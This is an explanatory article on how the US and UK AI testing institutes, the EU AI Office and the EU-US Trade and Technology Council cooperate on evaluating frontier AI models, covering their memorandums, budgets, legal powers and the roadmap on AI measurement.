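# AI safety cooperation between governments: the US-UK institute exchange and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council

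## Why governments test AI together, and who does the testing

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test the most capable AI models, and these bodies have begun to test models together and share findings with one another. Most of the agreements they work under have only two parties, or a few that chose one another, and hardly any are legally binding. The best-known examples of this cooperation are the memorandum that the US and British institutes signed in April 2024 and the AI work of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum of ministers and working groups that opened in 2021.

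The testers focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. For example, to find out whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, testers build a practice network with known weaknesses and give the model software for issuing commands to it. They set the model a goal, record how far it gets over many attempts, and compare the result with those of earlier models or human specialists. To test safeguards, they leave the protections on and try to get round them.

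Safeguards get in the way of the first kind of test, because testers can't learn from a refusal what the model could have done. Developers therefore often give testers versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American testing body.

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model by an outside body before the developer releases it. If the testers find a fault, the developer can fix it before the public has the model. The testers depend on the developer for access, because at that stage only the developer has a copy.

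### What one government gains from another's results

Most leading models outside China come from American companies, and people use them nearly everywhere. Britain depends on them too. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, so the Indian Express exaggerated only slightly in October 2026 when it described Britain as home to no major AI developer. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged this dependence when he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is. He was speaking a month after reports that the White House had asked two American developers to hold new models back from British testers.

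The risks also cross borders. If a model can find flaws in widely used banking software, an attacker can use the model against a bank in Frankfurt as easily as one in Chicago. It makes little difference which government's testers notice this ability first, as long as they tell the others.

Another reason to test together is the shortage of people who can do the work. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as thin, even thinner than the small EU unit that oversees the riskiest models. If two governments divide the tests between them, or one reuses the other's methods, both get more out of the same few specialists.

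Governments also have reasons to withhold findings from each other. NIST's notice presents testing partly as a way for officials to understand the state of international AI competition. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) justifies more money for the American testers partly by the goal of US "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A government may prefer not to share findings that serve that goal. Some of the American tests also take place in classified settings, which limits what the testers can share even with an ally.

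### The Bletchley summit and the British institute

Political attention to AI safety rose through 2023 and culminated that November in the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Several leading developers also agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before release. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States announced its own the same week.

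In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British body (UK AISI) the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a notice from the aerospace and defence trade association ADS. On its website, the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, tests leading models before and after release, and informs allied governments as well as its own. It also publishes its testing software, Inspect, so other governments can run the same tests without having to write them again. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the institute's parent ministry and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

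None of this gives the institute power over companies. It gets access to models before release through voluntary agreements with the major developers. A developer that declines to share a model, or shares it late, does not break any British law on AI testing.

Press accounts usually put the institute's budget at about £66 million a year. An opinion column in Mint adds £240 million that the government supposedly gave it in 2025, which greatly overstates its funding. DSIT (2025), the spending plan of the science ministry that then housed the institute, lists £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years after that. The £240 million is the sum of those four later budgets, and the annual budget fell slightly in April 2026. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional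 £120 million but did not say over what period.

### The American body and its agreements with companies

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) began as part of NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its mission also changed, according to the German Marshall Fund, from advancing "the science of AI safety" to evaluating and enhancing American innovation.

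Testing continued under the new administration. In August 2024 the institute had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI later renegotiated to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These are also voluntary, and they provide for evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part. NIST said CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

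CAISI also has a weak legal basis at home. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), which suggests how much had depended until then on the administration's decisions. The administration has since renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November 2026. According to the same article, the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The 2026 testing agreements and budget papers still use the name CAISI.

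CAISI's budget is usually given as $10 million a year, which is roughly right. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to the House members who draft spending bills, describes that sum as part of the $55 million Congress gave NIST for AI work. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes Congress's wording as "up to" $10 million, so the figure is a ceiling. NIST's slides list $11.0 million for CAISI and a request for $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which is consistent with the British figure of £60 million at around $1.33 to the pound. The comparison probably understates the American effort somewhat, since people from other agencies join in the evaluations. Even so, the United States has most of the companies but a much smaller testing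 body, which gives Washington a practical reason to want British results.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, founded the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026). The office is a regulator that supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It has been able to enforce these providers' obligations since 2 August 2026 (law firm Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

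Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to demand technical documents and other information from a provider. If those prove insufficient, or if the office's panel of scientific advisers raises an alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. Article 93 allows it to require changes and, in the extreme case, to restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the provider withdraw it. Providers that don't comply can be fined up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

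The British and American bodies test models with companies' consent, while the AI Office can compel a company to open its model. The difference is a little smaller in practice. The Act does not require the office to approve a general-purpose model before release, and the office does its own evaluation when documents fall short, so it does not routinely test models before deployment, as the other two bodies try to do. For now it also relies on consent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet the Act's obligations. The Commission has promised signatories fewer requests for information than companies that stay out, the most prominent of which is Meta.

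Staffing is the other limit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a parliamentary answer that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph. An amending law of July 2026 added to the office's workload by giving it sole oversight of AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

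Legal powers to demand information also make sharing it harder. Information that a company is legally required to hand over comes with duties of confidentiality, and Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI is a regulator, so it is unclear how much the AI Office could tell them.

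### The instruments governments can sign

Governments can formalize such cooperation through four main kinds of instrument, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | What signature takes | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Ministers or officials agree on a text and publish it, often without signing anything | No legal claim; some embarrassment |
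| Memorandum of understanding | A minister or agency head signs, with no vote in a legislature | Normally no legal claim; the partner can complain or stop cooperating |
| Executive agreement (a US category) | The president or a delegate signs, relying on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own powers, and the administration reports it to Congress | A breach of international law; the partner can demand reparation and, if the breach is serious, suspend its own obligations |
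| Treaty | In the US, two-thirds of the senators present must consent before ratification; in Britain, the government first lays the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days | As for an executive agreement; some treaties also provide for a court or arbitrators |

The only step up that changes an agreement's legal force is the one from memorandum to executive agreement. Under international law, an executive agreement is a treaty like any other. It differs from what the United States calls a treaty in the American procedure it follows, and therefore in how much domestic support it has gathered by the time it takes effect.

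A document's title also doesn't determine whether it is legally binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister insisted he had never meant to conclude one. Officials who want a memorandum to have no legal force therefore write that the participants "will" do something, instead of the "shall" used in treaties. Even a non-binding text can require internal approval before it is signed. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision to sign an addition to a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland, because the member states' ministers had not approved it first.

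All four instruments are promises between governments. Even a treaty would not by itself oblige an American company to show an unreleased model to British testers. The company would have to agree, or a domestic US law would have to compel it.

### Timeline

- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the Bletchley summit; Britain and the United States announce their institutes.
- **January 2024:** The European Commission founds the AI Office.
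- **April 2024:** The US and British institutes sign their memorandum; the Trade and Technology Council holds its sixth ministerial meeting.
- **August 2024:** US AISI announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI; the EU AI Act enters into force.
- **November 2024:** Government testing bodies form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
- **February 2025:** Britain renames its body the AI Security Institute.
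- **June 2025:** The United States renames its body CAISI.
- **May 2026:** CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **August 2026:** The AI Office gains its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models.
- **November 2026:** The Associated Press reports that CAISI has become CAISSI.

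## What the United States and the United Kingdom agreed on paper

The cooperation between the British and American testing bodies is based on two memorandums of understanding. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed the first in Washington on 1 April 2024. It deals only with AI safety. President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed the second, the Technology Prosperity Deal, in September 2025. It covers the testing bodies along with many other subjects, from data centres to nuclear fuel.

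### The 2024 memorandum, clause by clause

Most of what outsiders know about the 2024 memorandum comes from the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a short note that summarises its "key elements". The government's web page for the memorandum offers no other document, and the full text does not seem to be public in either country. The UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), a written statement that Donelan made two weeks after the signing, lists almost the same activities.

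The summary lists what the two institutes "intend" to do. The table shows what keeping each promise would require, and whether someone outside the two governments could tell if it had been kept.

| What the institutes or governments intend to do | What would count as keeping the promise | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes | Both institutes run comparable tests and score them in the same way | Partly, by comparing the methods in their published reports |
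| Perform at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model | One such test, at any time | Yes, if the institutes publish it |
| Collaborate on technical research | A single joint project would probably be enough | Yes for published papers, no for the rest |
| Explore staff exchanges | Talking about exchanges, even if nobody moves | Only if one of the institutes reports it |
| Share information across all their activities | Each institute passes on what it learns unless a law or contract prevents it | No |
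| Build similar partnerships with other countries and work on international standards | New agreements, and joint proposals for standards | Yes for agreements and finished standards; hardly for each side's contribution |

The joint test is the easiest promise to check. It is also easy to keep, because the institutes could test a publicly accessible model without having to persuade a company to share anything secret. By November 2024 they had gone beyond this minimum and published results from a model they had tested together before its release.

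The shared approach to evaluations is harder to achieve. A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts testers allow, what software tools they provide, and how they phrase the task. If one institute gives a model ten attempts to break into a practice network and the other gives it one, their results can differ widely. The institutes therefore need to agree on these details before either can rely on the other's results.

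In a joint Reuters interview with Raimondo, carried by Insurance Journal (2024), Donelan also said that in some areas the institutes were "dividing and conquering and really specializing". She didn't name the areas, and the published summary has no clause on specialisation. If each institute leaves some fields to the other, it has to trust tests it can no longer repeat, and it loses more when the other holds something back.

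Under the memorandum, the institutes will share information only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Laws on official secrets and commercial confidentiality would limit sharing anyway. The mention of contracts probably matters more in practice, because it covers the institutes' testing agreements with developers. If such an agreement requires UK AISI to keep a finding confidential, UK AISI can withhold it from the Americans without breaking the memorandum. Outsiders can't judge whether the institutes keep their promise to share, because they don't know what either one has found or what its contracts allow.

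According to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the agreement was also meant to let the institutes "share model access". The published summary contains no such promise, and the institutes probably could not have made one without the developers' consent. The Independent instead attributed pre-release testing to the developers' voluntary promises at Bletchley.

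Britain has since made its own arrangements with companies. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, the company intends to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* provides for an exchange of technical information and is expressly voluntary. So the White House's reported request in 2026 to keep new models from British testers did not break any published term of the 2024 memorandum.

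Donelan's statement to Parliament was slightly firmer on standards than the summary. She told members that the institutes "will" work together to develop international standards for safety testing, and she named the Seoul summit of May 2024 as one place to pursue cooperation with other countries. In her speech at the signing, *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo similarly predicted a global network built from many links between government-backed scientific bodies. The two governments publicly followed through on this part of the agreement when they helped found the Network in November 2024.

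### What the memorandum leaves out

The published terms include no funding, deadlines, duty to act on test results, authority over companies or way to settle disputes. The full text could include some of these, though ministers would have had good reason to announce a budget or a deadline if they had agreed on one.

Each side pays for its own work. Britain had committed £100 million to its institute and the United States $10 million, TIME reported in April 2024. Donelan told the magazine that the American figure left out expertise elsewhere in the US government, and that the Americans could "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their institute. The published terms don't set how much either government should contribute, so a later cut to either budget would not break them.

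According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the partnership took effect immediately, but it set no dates for its activities, including the joint test. The lack of deadlines is odd given how urgent both ministers said the work was. Donelan told Reuters that "time is of the essence" because much more capable models were about to come out.

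The most serious gap is the lack of any duty to act on test results. Raimondo told Reuters that she worried especially about AI in bioterrorism or a nuclear war simulation, and that governments needed "zero tolerance" for using models for such purposes. But if a joint test had found a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the published terms would not have required either government to warn the public, ask the developer to delay the release, or do anything else.

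The memorandum does not bind developers either, and Britain had no plans for a law that would. Donelan told TIME that it would not be right "to rush to legislate". SiliconANGLE's *US and UK governments agree deal to collaborate on AI safety testing* (2024) pointed out that the American government has more influence over the companies. That influence gave Britain a reason to want the partnership, but the memorandum does not oblige Washington to use it on Britain's behalf.

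If one institute suspects the other of holding back results, it can raise the matter with the other's officials or start holding back its own results. It would struggle to prove a breach, because the promises are to "explore" staff exchanges and to share information subject to unseen contracts.

### The comparison with GCHQ and the NSA

According to SiliconANGLE, Donelan told the Financial Times that the partnership was modelled on an older one between GCHQ and the National Security Agency (NSA), the British and American intelligence agencies that intercept and decode foreign communications. Computing's *UK and USA sign joint agreement on AI safety* repeats the comparison as fact and dates the intelligence partnership to before the Second World War, which is too early. The partnership grew out of codebreaking during the war, and the two countries put it on a lasting basis in an agreement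 in March 1946. The NSA was not created until 1952.

Neither the Commerce Department's announcement of the 2024 memorandum nor Raimondo's prepared remarks mention the intelligence agencies. The comparison with GCHQ and the NSA does fit in some respects, since those agencies divide work and exchange staff, and the institutes hoped to do both.

However, the comparison with intelligence sharing fails on the most basic point, the source of the material. Intelligence agencies collect communications themselves and can use legal powers when they need a telephone company's help, so each has material of its own to exchange. The testing institutes can exchange methods and staff freely, but what they learn from an unreleased model depends on a company's goodwill.

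The 1946 agreement, which the agencies declassified in 2010, also differs in making sharing the default. Each side was to give the other everything its codebreaking produced, apart from exceptions that one side requested and the other accepted. Under the 2024 memorandum, an institute's contract with a company can stop an exchange, and the partner institute has no say in that contract.

The two partnerships also treat outsiders differently. The 1946 agreement restricted what either side could do with third countries because secrecy was essential to the work. The institutes wanted to bring in more countries and give researchers around the world a common scientific basis for testing. Some of their findings need secrecy, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, but much of their work is more useful when others can examine and repeat it.

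Donelan's comparison to GCHQ and the NSA seems better read as a statement of ambition than as a description of what she signed. Those agencies and their wartime predecessors had worked together for about eight decades, while the AI institutes were five months old.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The White House published the full text of the second memorandum as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. The two governments signed it on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the British prime minister's country residence, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technologies. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a combined £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the memorandum, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026).

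The deal's AI section has eight areas of cooperation. They include joint research programmes that use AI in medicine and fusion energy, work on models for space missions, and the promotion of American and British exports of chips, data centres and models. The testing bodies come last. CAISI and UK AISI are to have "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation", and the governments name three ways to pursue it:

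- working towards best practices in metrology, which is the science of measurement, and in standards for AI models
- improving understanding of what the most advanced models can do
- exchanging staff between the institutes

The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) lists the two countries' testing bodies first among the deal's AI measures. According to the announcement, the deal "strengthens and refocuses" their partnership.

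The vocabulary shows the new focus. The word "safety" appears a dozen times in the short summary of the 2024 memorandum but only once in the full text of the 2025 deal, in the passage on nuclear power. At the 2024 signing, Raimondo called AI "the defining technology of our generation" and then discussed its risks to national security and society. The AI section of the 2025 deal begins with nearly the same phrase but continues with AI's "limitless opportunities". It describes measurement and evaluation as ways to help people adopt AI and to "advance our collective security".

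It is less clear how much this changes the testers' work. To find out if a model can attack a computer network, they need the same practice network and scoring whether they call the purpose safety or security. Both texts cover staff exchanges and standards. The 2025 wording on staff exchanges is slightly stronger, because the institutes are no longer just to "explore" them.

But the AI section of the deal leaves out some of the 2024 promises, including a joint test, a general commitment to share information between the institutes, and a plan to build similar safety partnerships with other countries. It also omits Raimondo's concern for risks to "broader society". An official who wanted to cut joint work on, say, how chatbots affect their users' mental health could more easily justify it with the 2025 text than with the 2024 one.

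The deal does not replace the 2024 memorandum. One of its closing provisions leaves existing agreements between the two governments unchanged, and the memorandum's published terms set no end date. On paper, the institutes can keep working under the memorandum whatever happens to the deal.

### A technology deal tied to trade

Like the 2024 memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal is not legally binding. Its final sections rule out any binding obligation or commitment to spend money. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) calls it "relatively light on detail" and notes that it commits neither government to specific changes in policy or law.

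The deal includes some procedures that the 2024 summary lacks. Ministers are to set up a working group within six months and hold a formal review every year. Either government can leave by giving written notice, and if the two can't agree on an end date, the deal ends 180 days after the notice.

Under Section III, the deal takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate trade agreement the two governments reached in May 2025. The text does not define substantive progress or name anyone to judge it. The six months and the yearly reviews also count from the day the deal takes effect. Either government can therefore halt the deal by declaring itself dissatisfied with the trade talks, without giving notice that it wants to leave.

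The United States suspended the deal within three months. British officials confirmed on 15 December 2025 that it had done so the week before, according to a Financial Times report cited in Business Recorder's *US suspends technology deal with Britain, FT reports* (2025). Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, invoked Section III in a statement quoted in China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025). He wrote that Britain would have to make "substantial progress" on trade before the deal could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*.

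The reported American complaints concerned Britain's digital regulation, food standards and rules on industrial goods, not how the two institutes test models. The institutes' part of the deal stopped because the governments had packaged it with subjects on which they disagreed. The published terms of the 2024 memorandum have no such link to trade, so although that document looks weaker, it is less exposed to trade disputes.

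The British government said it wanted to resume work as quickly as possible. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported a cautious restart, with talks on civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The Financial Times also reported that the AI and quantum parts were not moving forward, according to *СМИ* (2026) by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

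The US-UK deal had stalled, but in June 2026 Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, suggested that Britain and the EU explore a similar technology partnership, Martuscelli (2026) reported in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*.

The trade dispute continued, with Britain's digital services tax as one of its main subjects. The tax takes 2 percent of what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. In August 2026, Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax after Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). At the end of October, Kirkwood still described the deal's revival as "partial". The two governments had not settled their differences over the tax or Britain's online safety rules, and companies had abandoned some of the promised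 investments. Neither government appears to have given notice to end the deal, but its AI part seems to have made no progress since the suspension.

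## What the EU-US Trade and Technology Council set out to do on AI

The EU and the United States began combining AI and trade in the Trade and Technology Council in September 2021, before the Technology Prosperity Deal did the same. AI was one of dozens of subjects the Council covered, and the Council had no testers of its own and no power over companies. Its AI work aimed to bring the two sides' vocabulary, technical standards and ways of measuring risk closer together, at a time when the EU was writing a binding AI law and the United States preferred voluntary guidance.

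### Co-chairs, working groups and meetings

Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis, both executive vice-presidents of the European Commission, chaired the Council for the EU. Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai chaired it for the United States. The same five chaired the first and last meetings. Raimondo came to the last one, in Leuven, three days after signing the memorandum with Britain.

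Between meetings, officials worked in ten groups. The first, on technology standards, covered AI. The other nine dealt with clean technology, supply chains, the security of communications equipment, data and online platforms, the misuse of technology, export controls, investment screening, small firms' use of digital tools, and global trade problems. Officials therefore handled AI mainly as a standards issue, alongside 3D printing and plastics recycling. NIST took part for the US, more than a year before US AISI was set up within it.

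AI took up little of the Council's published output. The joint statement from the third meeting ran to eleven pages, according to Agence Europe's *EU and Washington note tangible progress*. Four of its paragraphs dealt mainly with AI, and others covered topics such as Russian disinformation, undersea cables and internet connections for Jamaican schools.

| Meeting | What the two sides undertook on AI |
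|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, September 2021 | Develop trustworthy AI that respects human rights; discuss tools for measuring it; study AI's effect on jobs |
| Paris-Saclay, May 2022 | Write a joint roadmap on evaluating AI and managing its risks |
| College Park, Maryland, December 2022 | Carry out the roadmap; run a pilot project on privacy; explore joint research |
| Luleå, Sweden, May 2023 | Give special attention to generative AI in the roadmap's work |
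| Washington, January 2024 | Continue to cooperate on international AI governance |
| Leuven, Belgium, April 2024 | Set up a dialogue between the EU AI Office and US AISI |

### How a joint statement came about

Officials negotiated most of each statement before the politicians met. The American co-chairs could agree to it on the administration's authority, but the European side had to ask its member states. Since a 2016 Court of Justice ruling on a memorandum with Switzerland, the Commission has submitted such texts to the Council of the EU, which consists of member states' ministers and is separate from the Trade and Technology Council. The member states' ambassadors in Brussels, who meet in a committee known as Coreper, do most of the Council's work on these texts.

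Leaked drafts from late 2022 show how the joint statement for the College Park meeting on 5 December was prepared. According to the cover note of the Council of the EU's *Submission of the (draft) EU-US Joint Statement* (2022), the Commission said on 7 October that it intended to issue a statement, and it briefed the ambassadors on 26 October. It sent them the first draft, with the AI roadmap attached, on 18 November. The document was meant for restricted circulation, but the French news outlet Contexte had published it by 22 November, as Table.Media's *TTC* (2022) reported.

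The ambassadors discussed the draft on 23 November. They took note of what the Commission told them and agreed to return to the draft later, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record Permanent Representatives Committee* (2022). On 29 November the Commission presented a new version, published as the Council of the EU's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), with the passages still under negotiation with Washington in square brackets.

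The ambassadors seem to have rejected this version. The evidence is a leaked copy that Table.Media, a German news service, labelled as rejected by Coreper, the ambassadors' committee, without giving a reason. The official papers are at least consistent with a rejection. By the evening of Friday 2 December, the ambassadors' deputies had a third revision before them, according to the Council of the EU's *Provisional Agenda Permanent Representatives Committee (Part 1)* (2022). The agenda listed its approval only as a possibility, and by written procedure, in which governments reply in writing instead of meeting. The co-chairs were due to meet the following Monday.

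If the ambassadors did reject the text, AI was probably not the main reason. European governments were angry about the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law of August 2022 that subsidised electric cars assembled in North America. The draft of 29 November had only a placeholder for an American commitment to address their concerns. The *EU-US Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) replaced the placeholder with an acknowledgement of the EU's concerns and a promise to address them constructively. The AI roadmap was in the same package, so it had to wait until diplomats agreed on the wording about subsidies.

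The drafts also record two smaller disputes over the roadmap itself:

- One clause protected the "specificities and needs" of each side's legal system. The Americans wanted to limit this protection to matters of standardisation.
- Another clause concerned a planned collection of measurement tools. The EU wanted it to state that the collection would not constrain either side's "regulatory" activities, where the draft mentioned only "activities".

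The final text follows the European preference on both points. The member states had a practical reason to care about the wording. They adopted their common position on the EU AI Act on 6 December, the day after the College Park meeting, and would not have wanted an American company to cite a joint statement against a law they were still negotiating.

The Commission used the same procedure the following spring. Agence Europe reported that the Commission sent member states the draft for Luleå on 23 May 2023, a week before the meeting. Any change the Commission accepted from Washington could therefore raise objections from any of 27 governments with only days to go. This made ambitious wording harder to agree on, but the agreed text had more political support in Europe than the Commission could have given it alone.

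### The Joint Roadmap of December 2022

The Council's main AI document is the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*, dated 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The roadmap has no separate provisions for frontier models. It mentions the "emergent capabilities of large deep learning systems" only as one of several things that make AI hard to test. When officials later presented the roadmap to companies and civil society groups, ChatGPT was one of the subjects raised in questions.

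The first strand of work aimed at compatible definitions of words such as "risk", "harm", "bias" and "robustness", and a common taxonomy for sorting these concepts into categories. The definitions of risk, for example, differed. In the draft NIST framework that the Roadmap summarises, risk combines how likely an event is with how large its consequences, good or bad, would be. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. A company that wrote one risk assessment for both markets would have to work out which definition it was using.

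The second strand covered standards and tools. A technical standard is a published specification that many organisations agree to follow, such as a procedure for checking whether software that ranks job applicants treats men and women alike. The EU and the United States planned to identify international standards that interested them both, starting with trustworthiness, bias and risk management, and to encourage their experts to help write them.

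The Council's work was most likely to affect companies through international standards. European standards bodies can propose an international standard as a European one under the AI Act. If the EU accepts it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An American engineer who helps write an international standard can therefore influence what companies have to do in Europe, even though the US government has no say in the Act. This route is slow and uncertain, since the European bodies can also write their own text.

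The two sides planned to put the tools in a "shared hub/repository", a public website of metrics and methods for measuring how trustworthy an AI system is. A metric could be the difference between a system's error rates for two groups of people. They also planned to study the tools that companies, universities and others had already built, to find out what was missing. The hub was not to constrain regulation, so a company could not defend itself against a European regulator merely by showing that it had used a metric from the hub.

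The third strand was to monitor risks. Officials planned a tracker that would sort existing and emerging risks by context and use, drawing on data about incidents in which AI had caused harm. They also wanted "interoperable" tests, whose results would make sense in both the EU and the US. They recognised that accuracy alone does not determine whether a system is acceptable. The same error rate could be annoying in a film recommendation service and dangerous in a hospital.

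| Strand | Short-term steps | Long-term steps |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and taxonomies | Compare the terms in key EU and US documents and in international standards | Develop or revise a shared understanding of them |
| Standards | Survey relevant international standards and each side's part in writing them; choose some for cooperation; encourage experts to take part | Cooperate in international standards bodies on the chosen items; support experts who develop or apply the standards |
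| Tools and the shared hub | Set up a process for selecting and revising tools; agree on criteria for judging them | Choose metrics and methods for the hub; keep it up to date |
| Monitoring of risks | Decide how to track existing risks; choose a research method for testing emerging ones | Create benchmarks and evaluations; forecast future risks |

The two sides would also set up three expert groups, one for each strand, and give each a work plan. Later they would hold expert workshops, review progress and update the Roadmap if necessary.

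The Roadmap's only time frames are "short-term" and "long-term". It has no calendar dates or budget, and it does not name the offices responsible for each step. The Council could set deadlines, as it did in the College Park statement, where the two sides aimed for a common standard for charging electric lorries "by 2024 at the latest". The first draft had suggested an early 2023 launch for the privacy project, which was to assess ways of using health data without exposing patients, but the final statement has no launch date.

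The plans for joint testing also became vaguer. In the draft of 18 November, the long-term steps included developing testbeds (controlled environments for trying out AI systems) and conducting interoperable evaluations. In the final version, the two sides would only create "benchmarks and evaluations of AI risks", possibly informed by studies of incidents. It doesn't specify whether they would run these together.

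### Full autonomy and no standards of its own

At the public presentation of the Roadmap, officials from the Commission and NIST stated its limits more bluntly than the document does. The European Commission's one-page report of the event, *TTC Working Group 1*, includes the point "Retaining full autonomy, TTC will not produce standards".

Autonomy meant that each side would keep regulating AI as it saw fit. The Roadmap acknowledges that the EU and the United States may differ on who should assess risks, whether the law should require companies to have a risk management system, and how to balance binding and voluntary measures. The early November text had acknowledged only the first of these differences, so the two sides became more open about their disagreements as the negotiations went on.

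The Council left the writing of standards to bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where companies, researchers and national delegations draft them. Both sides had committed to World Trade Organization principles under which countries base their technical rules on open international standards where they can, so a standard for AI written by the EU and US alone would have been hard to reconcile with that commitment. Other countries would also have had little reason to adopt it.

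The Roadmap also contains no mutual recognition, under which each side would accept the other's test results or certificates as its own. In the College Park statement, the two sides did discuss extending existing mutual recognition agreements on marine equipment and on the inspection of medicine factories. Such agreements work when both sides already have comparable requirements and trust each other's inspectors. The United States had no federal AI requirements comparable to those the EU was drafting, so the two sides had little to recognise.

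The Roadmap could therefore lower a company's cost of doing business in both markets by letting it use the same terms and measurements in each, but it could not make the company's legal duties the same.

### What the two sides promised in Leuven

By the sixth meeting, on 4 and 5 April 2024, the EU had agreed on its AI Act and both sides had new AI bodies. In their joint statement (White House, 2024), they reaffirmed their "risk-based approach" and described transparency and risk reduction as key to safe AI. They promised to coordinate their positions in the G7, the OECD, the United Nations and other forums. They also encouraged developers to apply the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for makers of advanced AI that the G7 agreed on in October 2023.

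After their leaders had briefed each other on their mandates, the AI Office and US AISI committed to a new dialogue, mainly to exchange scientific information on subjects "such as, benchmarks, potential risks, and future technological trends".

This is a modest list, since officials can compare benchmarks or discuss where the technology is heading without revealing anything a company has told them in confidence. The published text does not mention joint tests, access to models, staff exchanges or sharing findings about a particular model, and it sets no date for a first session. The caution is understandable because the AI Office was a little over two months old and did not yet have its legal powers.

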